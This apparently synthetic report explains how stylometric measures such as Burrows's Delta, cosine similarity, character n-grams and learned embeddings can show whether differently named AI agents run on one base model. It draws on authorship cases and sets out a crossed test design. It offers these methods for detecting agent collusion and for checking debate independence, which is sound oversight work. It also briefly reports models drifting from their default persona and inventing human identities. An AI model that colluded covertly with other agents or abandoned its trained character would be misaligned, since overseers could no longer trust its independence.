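# Using writing style to detect one model behind several role-played agents

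## One model in several roles, and what "one author" can mean

Several AI agents with different names, opinions and manners can all run on a single language model. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, is one possible way to detect this from the text alone. Scholars have used it for more than a century, mainly to decide who wrote a disputed text. What it can show about AI agents depends on how much of a model's writing style stays the same when its role changes, and on what it means to call the agents "really one".

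Suppose that an operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets up and directs an agent, starts one model three times with different instructions, creating three agents to discuss a proposed tax on sugar. The Prosecutor looks for fraud in the industry's figures, the Poet defends the pleasure of eating, and the Economist estimates what the tax would cost. They disagree, and a reader of the transcript would count three participants.

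### How one model plays three parts

Given a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this procedure, which does not require a speaker with a fixed identity.

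The role comes in at the front of the text. Before the conversation begins, the operator puts a system prompt there: standing instructions that the other participants usually never see. The character, opinions and manner that the prompt assigns make up the persona. If s is the system prompt together with the conversation so far, and x₁, x₂, … xₙ are the tokens of the next reply, the probability of that reply is

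P(x₁, …, xₙ | s) = P(x₁ | s) · P(x₂ | s, x₁) · … · P(xₙ | s, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The function P is the same for the Prosecutor, the Poet and the Economist because the same weights (the network's numbers, fixed by training) compute it, and only s differs. Each persona is therefore a variant of one probability distribution over words, and a role-played agent is one of these variants running under its own name with its own conversation history.

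In this report, the base model is the trained model whose weights produce the text, whatever role it plays. Shanahan and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a network that has only been through pre-training, in which it learns to predict a vast body of human writing. Most agents that people meet run on models that have also been through post-training, in which developers adjust the weights so that the model answers as a helpful character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls this character the Assistant and compares the model to an author who writes many characters. An operator's persona is therefore added to a role that the developer has already trained into the model.

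Marks and colleagues point out that to predict the next post in a web forum, a model has to simulate the participants, including their writing styles. A prompt that calls for a poet could therefore change the small words as well as the imagery. But a system prompt of a few lines settles very little about style. It may specify a poet who distrusts statistics, but it will hardly specify how often a sentence should open with "but", or whether a list should have a comma before its last item. The general tendencies in the model's weights have to determine those choices. Experiments are needed to show which effect is larger.

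### Habits that outlast the subject

The premise of stylometry is that some writing habits persist when topic and purpose change. In *Rowling and "Galbraith"*, the computer scientist Patrick Juola starts from the idea that "language is a set of choices" and that people settle into their choices. For example, a person might say that the salad fork is *to the left of* the plate, *on the left*, *at the left*, or *to the left side*. Juola knows of no difference in dialect or social standing that explains which phrase a person uses, but the same person tends to use the same one.

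In the mid-nineteenth century the logician Augustus De Morgan proposed average word length as a test of authorship. It works poorly because it is neither distinctive nor stable. Juola explains that most people are close to the average, and that a letter to a cousin has shorter words than a scientific article. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace did much better in the 1960s with *The Federalist Papers*, a set of American political essays, twelve of which could be by either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison. They counted function words, which are common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "by" whose rates depend little on the subject. Madison used "by" about twice as often as Hamilton and always wrote "whilst", where Hamilton always wrote "while".

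Suddaby and Ross (2026), in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, separate two tasks that are both called finding the author. Attribution means choosing the author from a list of candidates. Verification means deciding whether a given author wrote a text or, more generally, whether two texts have the same author. Attribution always finds a nearest candidate, even if the true author is missing from the list. Concluding that the Poet and the Economist on the sugar panel share a source therefore requires a threshold for how similar their writing must be.

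Suddaby and Ross also found that one author's style can vary with the form of writing. When they profiled the style of Percy Shelley, whom a few writers have credited with his wife's novel, they left out his essays, which were so unlike his novels that including them made attribution less accurate. They gave his poetry a separate profile. If one model played a Poet that answers in verse and an Economist that answers in paragraphs, the difference in form would raise the same difficulty, apart from any effect of the personas.

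### Rowling as Galbraith

The best-known success of stylometry came in July 2013. *The Cuckoo's Calling* had been published as the first novel of Robert Galbraith, and the *Sunday Times* had received an anonymous tip that J.K. Rowling was the author. Juola compared the book with a novel by Rowling and with one novel each by three British crime writers, Ruth Rendell, P.D. James and Val McDermid. He divided *The Cuckoo's Calling* into eleven sections and noted which author each section most resembled on each of four measurements.

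The results were more mixed than newspapers later reported. Six sections were closest to Rowling in their distribution of word lengths, and five were closest to James. On the 100 most common words, four sections were closest to Rowling, four to McDermid, and the other three were split between James and Rendell. On sequences of four characters, eight were closest to McDermid and three to Rowling. On pairs of adjacent words, nine of the eleven were closest to Rowling. She was the only author who came first or second on every measure. Within a day of the newspaper asking her agent, she confirmed that she had written the book.

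Juola called the analysis "suggestive" at best. He estimated that a random author would land in the nearer half on all four measurements about one time in sixteen, but this assumes the measurements are independent, and measurements of the same text are not. Even if the estimate were right, about six in every hundred novelists would pass. A good part of the conclusion's strength came from the tip, which had already narrowed the field to one name.

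Orekhov (2024), in *Does Burrows' Delta Really Confirm That Rowling and Galbraith Are the Same Author?*, re-examined the case using newer comparison novels and Delta, a standard distance based on the rates of the most common words. Rowling remained the most likely author, but only narrowly. In the comparison with detective fiction, one of Stuart Turton's novels was closer to Galbraith's book (0.89) than the first Harry Potter novel was (0.94). In the comparison with fantasy novels, the Potter books were between 1.00 and 1.11 from Galbraith's, whereas *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* was never more than 0.79 from another Potter book. Galbraith's distance from Rowling fell in the range that Orekhov found between different authors. A distance can be interpreted only by comparing it with the distances to other texts, and this will be just as true of agents.

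### Pessoa as four poets

Rowling took a pen name and a new genre, but the Portuguese poet Fernando Pessoa (1888–1935) went much further. He wrote as invented poets, whom he called heteronyms, each with his own biography, appearance and view of the world. The three most important, Alberto Caeiro, Álvaro de Campos and Ricardo Reis, all appeared in 1914. Pessoa's heteronyms are probably the closest human precedent for one model writing under several personas.

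Skorinkin and Orekhov (2023), in *Reis melhor do que eu*, tested whether Delta would group together the poems Pessoa wrote under four names. They pooled the poems under each name, split them randomly into batches of at least 10,000 words, and compared the batches on the 100 most common words. Each name formed its own cluster. The result was the same when they reshuffled the poems, added eight other poets who wrote in Portuguese, or used the 500 most common words. Batches by the same author were usually 0.5 to 0.65 apart, and batches by different authors were usually more than 1 apart. Reis's poems were 1.02 from the nearest batch Pessoa had signed with his own name, no closer than they were to the Brazilian poet Carlos Drummond de Andrade.

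Pessoa's own style was still detectable in two of the three heteronyms. When Skorinkin and Orekhov tested a single batch by Caeiro or de Campos without the other heteronyms, its nearest neighbour was Pessoa's own verse, though the distance was typical of texts by different authors. Choosing the nearest match from a list of candidates would therefore have correctly identified Pessoa for these two, but someone using the usual distances to judge whether the two texts shared an author would have concluded that they did not.

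Romain Gary is a second case, though the evidence is weaker. In the 1970s he published novels as Émile Ajar and denied it until his death. In *Two methods of Author Identification* (1996), Tirvengadum found that the first Ajar novel used common words much as Gary's own books did, but the second, *La Vie devant soi*, did not. It correlated at 0.78 and 0.80 with two Gary novels, which correlated at 0.95 with each other. She concluded that a writer can manipulate habits that stylometrists assume are unconscious. But nearly all the other French novels in her comparison, by Camus, Gide and Mauriac, also correlated at 0.94 to 0.96 with one another. So the measure could detect an unusual book, but it could hardly have identified Gary's writing even when he wasn't disguising it.

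Most invented voices are less distinct than Pessoa's. Skorinkin and Orekhov cite work on early modern drama showing that one playwright's characters differ measurably from each other, but less than playwrights do. They suggest a scale from the plain pen name to the fully independent literary personality. Where a system prompt puts a model on that scale is an open question. A two-line persona looks more like a pen name, but the model could be closer to the other end because it has learned from the prose of many people, while Pessoa had to invent his poets himself.

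### Three claims in "really one"

The claim that the Prosecutor, the Poet and the Economist are one agent may mean that they share a base model, an underlying character, or a controller. One of these can easily be true without the others, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

A model's weights produce the small writing habits that stylometry counts, so if the Poet and the Economist share these habits much more than agents on other models do under similar instructions, that is evidence of common weights. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) give a reason to expect this in *Beyond "AI Language"*, where they argue that each model's output is like an idiolect, the language of one individual, which emerges from a history of use and stays fairly stable across topics. They use "style" more strictly, for what a writer chooses and can adjust. If the distinction carries over to role-play, a persona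 prompt would change the style but leave much of the idiolect intact. Their texts can't be used to test this, because they gave every model the same neutral system prompt and no role.

To say that the three roles share a character is to claim that one default set of values or preferences persists across them and shows in what the agents recommend, refuse or let pass. Word counts are of little help here, because a prosecutor and a defence lawyer can punctuate alike and want opposite verdicts. The evidence has to come from behaviour across roles or from the model's internal activity. In a study published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, researchers prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded the internal activity for each. The roles differed mainly in how close they were to the trained Assistant. This shows that the default character is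 a reference point in the model's range of roles, but not that the Assistant persists while the model plays a ghost. When the researchers pushed the activity away from the Assistant, some models invented human life stories and new names for themselves. Long therapy-style or philosophical conversations caused a drift in the same direction without any such push. Anthropic describes the models as "only loosely tethered" to their default.

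Shanahan and colleagues would go further and deny that there is any true voice under the roles. In their example, a user plays twenty questions with a model, asking it to think of an object, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, so it had not chosen an object beforehand. They see characters in the same way, as "role-play all the way down". They were writing in 2023 about models before post-training, and a trained default character makes the picture somewhat less fluid. A model can still have a recognisable style on this view, because a steady rate of "but" is a property of its output distribution and doesn't require an underlying self.

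A shared style is also not evidence of a hidden plan. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model has any agency beyond the character it presents. On one view, the model plays the Assistant for its own reasons. On another, it is like a simulation engine that runs the character and has no goals of its own. The Prosecutor and the Poet could use function words in the same way under either view, so finding that they do doesn't favor one over the other.

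Style is weakest as evidence that agents share a controller, which is a claim about people and their purposes. Agents that share a model may still work for rival companies, since both can rent the same commercial model. One company may also run its agents on two different models, which would hide the connection from any test of style. To show common control, an investigator needs account records, payment details, the timing of posts, the instructions given to the agents, or the messages between them.

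Such a test has three practical uses. People who let several agents debate a question can check whether the debaters are independent, or whether agreement among five of them is closer to one model's answer counted five times. Investigators can use style, as one clue among others, to look for one author behind many accounts or for collusion between agents. Developers who have a model write training data under thousands of personas can check whether the text is diverse. This last check concerns only the text, so it applies whoever the author is.

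## Measuring how alike two agents write

To compare the Prosecutor's writing with the Poet's, a program turns each agent's text into a list of numbers and then reduces the two lists to one score. Either step can introduce errors. The ideal feature would differ between base models but stay the same when an operator changes the persona or subject, and nobody has found one. Wang (2026) argues in *Authorship identification under domain shift* that no feature is inherently independent of topic, because the result also depends on how a program encodes and scores the feature and on which texts researchers use for the test.

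### Features that a program can count

The crudest features describe the shape of a reply. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to identify models from their ordinary output, used 25 of them, including the numbers of sentences, paragraphs, headings, bullet points, commas and semicolons. An operator can change most of these with one line in the system prompt, such as "answer in plain prose, without lists", and a debate platform that strips formatting changes them for every agent. The topic affects these features less than the type of task does, since almost any model answers a request for a recipe with a numbered list. Many of the 25 are raw counts, so a talkative persona has more commas because it writes more. Dividing by the number of words removes most of that effect.

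Function words are harder for an operator to control. The program counts how often each word on a fixed list occurs per thousand words. Suddaby and Ross point out that there is no authoritative list, so scholars often use the most frequent words in their collection, commonly between 50 and 500 according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026). Longer lists include more words that depend on a text's subject. In *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015) ranked the words in 75 British novels by frequency. The words ranked 101 to 105 were "down", "might", "think", "such" and "made", while those ranked 901 to 905 included "gold", "Robert" and "honest". To keep out subject-specific words, Suddaby and Ross dropped any word that occurred in fewer than 70% of their texts. Topic can affect even the most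 common words. Wang cites a study of two Greek newspaper writers in which it significantly affected four of ten frequent function words.

A persona can change function-word rates indirectly, because a memoirist needs "I" and a lawyer needs "shall". In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had a Qwen 3 model write posts on behalf of 50 real bloggers, with and without information about each blogger's style. Without it, the similarity between the function-word rates in the model's posts and the blogger's own was 0.741. The most effective prompt, a detailed written profile of the blogger, raised it to 0.761. The increase was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the prompts asked the model to imitate ordinary bloggers, and a more extreme character might change the rates more.

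A character n-gram is a run of n adjacent characters, including spaces. "The quick" contains the 3-grams "The", "he " and "e q". Counting n-grams captures word endings, spelling, contractions and, if the program keeps it, punctuation, without any grammatical analysis. The result is a list of several thousand rates, one for each n-gram. A persona that writes in dialect or avoids contractions will change many of these rates together. The topic also affects them, since everyone on a panel about sugar will produce "sug", "uga" and "gar".

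How much this matters is unclear. Suddaby and Ross cite work from 2013 in which character n-grams were more robust than frequent words to changes in genre or topic. Wang cites a controlled experiment from 2020 in which the accuracy of a classifier using 3-grams fell from 100% to 44.6% when the researchers swapped the domains used for training and testing. The findings are compatible because a swap makes subject cues misleading, while an ordinary change of topic only makes them useless.

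Part-of-speech sequences remove the vocabulary. A program called a tagger replaces every word with its grammatical class, so "the tax hurts poor families" becomes determiner, noun, verb, adjective, noun, and "sugar" and "tobacco" get the same tag. The features are how often each single tag, pair of tags and triple of tags occurs. A persona can still alter the tag sequences, for instance by speaking in commands or fragments, but an operator would rarely specify the sequences directly.

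*The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) measured how much topic affects each feature, using 508 articles by 13 *Guardian* columnists on four topics. In each run, a classifier was trained to recognise half of the columnists from articles on one topic and the other half from articles on another, then tested with the topics swapped. A classifier that had learned topics would tend to mistake a columnist for someone in the opposite half, whereas errors caused by similar styles would not favour that half. Across 100 such arrangements, general stylometric counts combined with part-of-speech tags caused the least confusion between the halves. Simple word sequences did better than features from BERT and RoBERTa, two neural language models of the late 2010s.

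Grammar can still vary with topic and genre. Wang notes that syntactic features performed worse on three of the four tasks in a 2018 study that researchers often cite as showing that syntax is independent of topic. Genre also affects the tags, since encyclopedias contain many proper nouns regardless of who writes them. For the same reason, an agent playing an archivist and an agent playing a coach could differ in their tags.

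### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed Delta, the distance behind the results on Rowling and Pessoa. It depends on a reference population, a set of texts known to come from other authors or models, which shows how much each word's rate normally varies. For word i, let fᵢ(A) be its rate in A's text, μᵢ its mean rate in the reference texts and σᵢ the standard deviation of that rate. The z-score gives A's departure from the mean in standard deviations:

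zᵢ(A) = (fᵢ(A) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Delta is the mean absolute difference between two agents' z-scores over n words, as in the formula that Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, give:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Two texts with identical rates have a Delta of 0, and there is no upper limit. Burrows divided by the standard deviation to "treat all of these words as markers of potentially equal power". Evert and colleagues found that without this step, words beyond the hundred most common hardly affected the result.

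An invented example using the rates of four words shows how a change of role affects the score. Agent A plays an economist. Agent B runs on the same model but plays a poet who talks about himself. Agent C also plays an economist but runs on a different model. The table gives each word's rate per 1,000 words, followed in brackets by the z-score for the agents and the standard deviation for the reference texts.

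| Word | Reference mean (SD) | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 55 (5) | 60 (1) | 57.5 (0.5) | 50 (−1) |
| of | 28 (4) | 32 (1) | 30 (0.5) | 24 (−1) |
| but | 5 (1.5) | 3.5 (−1) | 3.5 (−1) | 6.5 (1) |
| I | 10 (6) | 4 (−1) | 16 (1) | 4 (−1) |

For A and B, the differences in z-score are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 2, which average 0.75. The same calculation gives 1.5 for A and C, and 1.75 for B and C. A and B, which run on the same model, are the closest pair, even though A and C have the same role.

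Pronin and Kazartsev recommend splitting a Delta into each word's contribution. Here "I" accounts for two of the three units of difference between A and B, and none of the difference between A and C. Without it, the distance from A to B falls to 0.33 and the distance from A to C rises to 2.0. The new role mainly changed the frequency of "I", which obscured most of the resemblance between A and B.

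However, an analyst who drops words after seeing the scores can push the result in either direction. Dropping "but" instead of "I" would put A and B 1.0 apart and A and C 1.33 apart, which is a much less clear result. The choice of which words to drop needs a reason that doesn't depend on the scores. Suddaby and Ross, for example, removed pronouns from their word lists, reasoning that pronouns can be too specific to a genre or topic.

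The reference texts also affect Delta, but only through the standard deviations, because the mean cancels out when one z-score is subtracted from another. If the reference population in the example included many diarists, and the standard deviation for "I" were 12 instead of 6, the distance between A and B would be 0.5. Rare words need long texts, because in a speech of 1,000 words, one extra "but" moves that word's z-score by two thirds of a standard deviation. Real comparisons use many more than four words, so some of these chance differences average out.

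### Cosine similarity and TF-IDF

Cosine similarity treats each list of numbers as an arrow from the origin and measures the angle between two arrows. For lists x and y,

cos(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σᵢ xᵢ² · √Σᵢ yᵢ²).

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Since word rates can't be negative, the cosine of two raw profiles is always between 0 and 1.

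On the raw rates in the example, the cosine is 0.983 for A and B and 0.997 for A and C. Both pairs look like near-perfect matches, and they are ranked in the wrong order. Because the formula squares the rates, "the" and "of" account for more than 99% of the sum of squares for A, and the angle depends almost entirely on these two words, which every English text uses heavily. "I" is the only other word frequent enough to make a visible difference, and only for B.

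The same thing happens with longer lists, because word frequencies fall steeply in any language. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. If 100 words followed this pattern exactly, the first would contribute about 61% of the sum of squares and the first ten about 95%. Any two long English texts show this steep drop, regardless of who wrote them.

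Grammatical tags behave similarly. *A practical approach to language complexity* (2012) reports a cosine of about 0.99 between the part-of-speech rates of English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, which is meant for learners. Short texts score lower because their rates vary more by chance, which probably partly explains why Sawant found values near 0.75 for posts of two or three paragraphs. A raw cosine of 0.98 between two agents is therefore no evidence of a shared model until someone shows that agents on different models score lower.

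Taking the cosine of the z-scores instead, which stylometrists call Cosine Delta, largely solves this problem. In the example, the cosine is 0.32 for A and B, −0.50 for A and C, and −0.95 for B and C, so A and B are again the closest pair. *Boosting word frequencies in authorship attribution* (2022) reports best F1 scores of 0.908 and 0.959 for Cosine Delta in two test scenarios, compared with 0.823 and 0.838 for Burrows's original. F1 is a measure of accuracy, and a perfect score is 1.

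Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, found that the cosine does better because it ignores the length of the arrows. They concluded that an author's identity lies more in the pattern of departures from the average across many words than in the size of those departures. This could help with role-play. If a persona exaggerated all of A's habits, doubling every z-score, Burrows's Delta would put the new text 1.0 away from A, but the cosine of the z-scores would still be 1. Ignoring length is a weakness when a text is very close to the average, because its arrow is short and the direction may be mostly due to chance.

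TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, handles common terms in a different way. It gives term t in document d the weight

w(t, d) = tf(t, d) · log(N / df(t)),

where tf(t, d) is the frequency of the term in the document, N is the number of documents and df(t) is the number of documents that contain the term. The terms may be words, character n-grams or tag sequences, and programs usually compare the resulting lists by cosine or pass them to a classifier.

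The logarithm raises the weight of unusual terms. In a set of ten transcripts, with natural logarithms, a word that occurs in only one is multiplied by 2.3, and a word that occurs in all ten is multiplied by zero. Plain TF-IDF therefore removes the function words that Delta relies on and emphasizes words that only one speaker uses. On the sugar panel that might be "whilst", but it is more likely to be "audit" for the Prosecutor and "honey" for the Poet. Common software adds 1 to the logarithm so that terms found in every transcript keep some weight. Modarres and colleagues apply the formula to part-of-speech sequences as well as to words and characters. Using part-of-speech sequences avoids most of the vocabulary problem, because the subject is not usually what makes a tag pair rare.

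### Learned authorship embeddings

Researchers can also train a neural network to find the features. The network turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The most widely used network for authorship is LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), from 2021. Researchers trained it on posts by a very large number of Reddit users to produce similar embeddings for samples by the same user and dissimilar ones for samples by different users. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) argues that, with enough varied authors, the network should learn to rely on what stays constant in each person's writing, chiefly style, and to ignore subjects, which change over time.

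LUAR combines a collection of short excerpts, such as 16 windows of 32 tokens each in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), into a single embedding. Cosine similarity measures how close two agents' embeddings are. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), one of the original LUAR models had the highest AUC of six style networks. AUC is the probability that a random pair of texts from the same source scores as more similar than a random pair from different sources, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sawant measured an AUC of 0.76 for LUAR on single posts by human bloggers and 0.96 when it combined five posts.

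Models trained to recognize authors also pick up some topic, because people return to the same subjects and training rewards any clue that helps identify the author. In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024), distances in a retrained version of LUAR correlated with differences in topic, but more strongly with differences in style. According to *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, it may be impossible to separate the two completely.

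A persona can change a LUAR embedding, but the base model seems to affect it more. In Sawant's experiment, mean similarity was 0.932 between posts Qwen wrote for the same blogger and 0.858 between posts it wrote for different bloggers. Some of that gap is probably due to topic, since each blogger's prompts came from that blogger's own posts. In a separate comparison, similarity was 0.918 among Qwen's posts and 0.839 among those of a second model, GLM-4, but 0.753 between the two models' posts.

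An analyst can't judge these figures on a scale taken from human writing. Pairs of samples by the same human blogger averaged 0.756, and pairs by different bloggers averaged 0.626. On that scale, Qwen and GLM-4 would look like the same person.

### General embeddings and prompt-neutralising

General text embeddings come from networks trained mainly to place texts with similar meanings close together, usually for search. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for example, turns a reply of any ordinary length into 1,536 numbers. A persona changes meaning more than anything else, so two agents that share a model may be far apart if one praises sugar and the other condemns it. Two agents on different models may be close if they make the same argument. The embeddings also capture some style. Modarres and colleagues found that stripping out formatting and punctuation made the embeddings less useful for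 identifying models.

How well these embeddings capture authorship depends on the task. In *AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, one of them reached an AUC of 0.920 at separating pairs of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. When the same embedding was used to search a large collection for other texts by an author, one appeared in the first five results only about 26% of the time. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested embeddings on news articles, half by a target journalist and half by others. The F1 score was between 0.50 and 0.51, about what guessing would achieve.

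One way to reduce the influence of the subject is to give every candidate model the same prompt and subtract what their answers have in common. Modarres and colleagues call the result a prompt-neutralised embedding. If e(p, m) is the embedding of model m's answer to prompt p, and K models have answered, then

ē(p) = (1/K) · Σₘ e(p, m)

e′(p, m) = e(p, m) − ē(p).

If every answer to a question about a sugar tax discusses obesity and prices, the average ē(p) contains that shared content, and subtracting it leaves what is unusual about each answer. In tests by Modarres and colleagues, this usually made models easier to tell apart. But the method needs an answer from every candidate to the same prompt, so they treat it as a diagnostic tool and not as a way to identify the source of a single reply found outside the tests.

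Role-play makes the method harder to apply. Subtracting the average removes only what all the answers share, so the Prosecutor's talk of fraud stays in the Prosecutor's embedding and becomes more prominent. To remove it, an investigator would have to give the Prosecutor's prompt to several models and subtract the average of their answers.

The average must also include agents other than the ones under suspicion. With only two agents, subtracting their mean leaves two arrows pointing in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1 whether or not the agents share a model. With three agents whose remaining arrows are equally long, the three pairwise cosines always average −0.5. A negative score in such a small group results from the arithmetic, so it is not evidence that the agents are independent.

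### Asking a language model to judge

The last option is to ask a language model whether the same author wrote both texts. The simplest prompt in *GerAV* (2026), a benchmark for German, is "Are the following two texts written by the same author?" with a request for "Yes" or "No". A longer version adds instructions to disregard topic and attend to features such as modal verbs, punctuation, rare words, humour and misspellings. The output is a verdict, sometimes with reasons. This method is probably the most sensitive to the persona, because a system prompt can easily set the features a reader notices first: sarcasm, formality and favourite expressions.

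Results vary widely between models. In *Better Call Claude*, Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues (2025) gave four models sequences of sentences from Reddit discussions and asked where the author changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 on the easy set and 0.66 on the hard one, where neighbouring sentences by different authors were often close in meaning. GPT-4o scored 0.55 and 0.51, hardly better than the score of about 0.49 for random guesses. Claude's answers correlated only weakly with differences in meaning (−0.21 on the easy set and −0.10 on the hard one), so it was not just detecting changes of subject. The prompt did help it by saying to expect about three authors. All four models are now well behind the best available, so the scores are better evidence of how much the choice of judge matters than of what a current model can do.

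A judge can also be inconsistent. Sawant prompted GLM-4 three times for each of ten bloggers to list five distinctive traits of the blogger's style. The overlap between two sets of traits for the same blogger averaged only 0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. When asked whether two texts could be by the same person, GLM-4 answered yes for only 30% of pairs that were by one blogger, compared with 36% of pairs in which one text was an imitation that Qwen had written with the help of contrasting examples.

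Giving the judge measurements of style can make it more reliable. When Zhang and Zhang asked GPT-4.1 directly whether a target journalist had written an article, its F1 score was 0.50. Adding figures such as average sentence length, punctuation counts and vocabulary size to the prompt raised the score to between 0.62 and 0.65.

Another approach uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token instead of asking it for a verdict. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) scores two texts by how much one helps a model predict the style of the other. This method clearly outperformed asking models of similar size directly, and it improved as the models grew. The score is continuous, so an investigator can compare it with the scores of known pairs, as they would a Delta or cosine score.

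## Designing the test and reaching a verdict

To interpret a similarity score, an analyst needs to know what scores to expect under two hypotheses. Under the same-model hypothesis, the Prosecutor and the Poet run on one base model, and any differences in their writing come from their personas and chance. Under the different-model hypothesis, they run on different base models, and any similarities arise because they answered the same question in the same format or because AI models tend to write alike.

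Different models can also be closely related. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models which developer's model had written a text. The models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Anthropic's Claude. One possible reason is distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. A test that includes only very dissimilar models will look more accurate than one that includes related models.

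### The crossed design

An experimenter can separate the model's effect from the persona's by running every model under every persona. The agents then form four kinds of pair.

| Pair | Example | What the similarity measures |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same persona | Two separate runs of the Poet on model 1 | How much one agent varies by chance |
| Same model, different persona | Prosecutor and Poet, both on model 1 | How much resemblance survives a change of role |
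| Different model, same persona | Poet on model 1, Poet on model 2 | How much resemblance the role produces without a shared model |
| Different model, different persona | Prosecutor on model 1, Poet on model 2 | How alike any two agents are on this task |

The verdict depends on whether the Prosecutor and the Poet write more alike when both run on model 1 than when one of them runs on model 2. The personas, topic, length and format are the same in both cases, so a consistent difference has to come from the model. The AUC summarises the result over many such pairs.

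The role may still affect writing style more than the model does. Two Poets on different models may well write more alike than a Poet and a Prosecutor on the same model, unlike the agents in the invented four-word example. Even so, the measure can detect a shared model as long as the analyst compares each Poet–Prosecutor pair only with other Poet–Prosecutor pairs.

Without such a comparison, even a very high score doesn't show that the same model wrote the texts. *LLMpedia* (2026) treats function-word cosines of 0.96 to 0.98 between personas as confirmation of a stable model identity, although long English texts by unrelated authors can score as high. Iakovlev and Littvay (2026), in *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, make a more informative comparison using reports by analysts at the US Congressional Research Service. The mean cosine was 0.83 between reports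 by the same analyst on different topics, and 0.72 between reports by different analysts on the same topic. The gap between these two means is the evidence of individual style.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) applied a crossed design to decisions instead of style. Two models rewrote complaints under a range of personas, and a system called Jev judged what remedy each complaint deserved. Among versions of the same complaint, about half of the variation in the probability Jev assigned to a monetary remedy depended on which model did the rewriting. Persona effects that appeared with both models accounted for about 1.6%. Another 39% came mostly from chance differences in wording but could also include effects that a persona had on only one of the models. The design couldn't separate the two. Running each combination of model and persona several times would help separate them, because the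 repeats show how much the wording varies by chance.

The number of pairs can make an experiment look larger than it is. Six models playing eight personas each give 48 agents and 1,128 pairs. Of these, 168 share a model but not a persona, 120 share a persona but not a model, and 840 share neither. But the 168 same-model pairs come from only six models, and one model with a very odd style could produce most of the effect. The analyst should therefore estimate the margin of error by resampling whole models, not single pairs.

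The models should also be of similar age. Rudnicka and Juzek gave the same prompts to models from 2024 and 2026 and found a shift in style between the generations. If model 1 dates from 2026 and model 2 from 2024, a test may detect the generation rather than the individual model.

### Controls as a procedure

An experimenter who controls the agents can take the following steps in order.

1. Give every agent identical tasks, with the same limits on length and format and the same sampling settings, which affect how varied a model's vocabulary is. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, did something similar when they tested whether eight simulated customers, such as an Anxious Inquirer and a Frustrated Complainer, had distinct styles. Every persona went through the same set of scenarios, so none had a subject of its own.

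2. Collect the replies before the agents have read one another's, then remove names, greetings, signatures and quotations. Debaters who quote each other will share phrases whatever models they run on. Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2013), in *Authorship Attribution*, removed the same kinds of material from emails before trying to identify their authors.

3. Pool several replies, from several tasks, into one text per agent. A word that occurs 5 times per 1,000 words will vary by about 2.2 either way in a text of 1,000 words. In 10,000 words its rate per 1,000 will vary by only about 0.7.

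4. Cut the pooled texts to equal length. Otherwise a talkative persona will have a steadier profile than a terse one, and the terse agents will look unusual because their word rates are noisier.

5. If the method involves training, hold out whole prompts and whole personas. A random split of the replies would put the Poet's answers about sugar in both the training and the test data, and the classifier could succeed by recognising the Poet or the question. With eight personas and twenty prompts, the experimenter might train on six personas and fifteen prompts, then test only on replies that combine the other two personas with the other five prompts. To find out whether the method works on unfamiliar models, the experimenter has to hold out whole models too.

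6. Score the pairs, then shuffle the model labels among the agents within each persona and calculate the AUC again. After a thousand shuffles, the share that score at least as high as the real labels estimates how often chance would produce the result.

Step 3 matters because a style can be distinctive on average and still be hard to recognise in one text. *PromptPrint* (2026) tested methods of identifying people from the prompts they typed to language models. A network using stylistic measurements best separated same-user scores from different-user scores as groups, by 0.95 standard deviations, which is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.75 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. But it ranked the right person first for only 25% of single prompts, the worst result of any method, because people's style changed with the topic and length of the prompt. Pooling texts helps less as more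 are added, however. When Zhang and Zhang doubled the number of sample articles for each journalist from five to ten, the F1 score of their best method rose by only 0.03.

Shuffling the labels in step 6 rules out chance and some scoring errors, but not confounds. When Konnelly and colleagues shuffled their persona labels, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which they took as confirmation that their measure detected real persona identity. However, if every agent on model 1 had written in bullet points because of a platform setting, the real labels would still score well and the shuffled ones would still score 0.5. Only the earlier steps can prevent such a confound.

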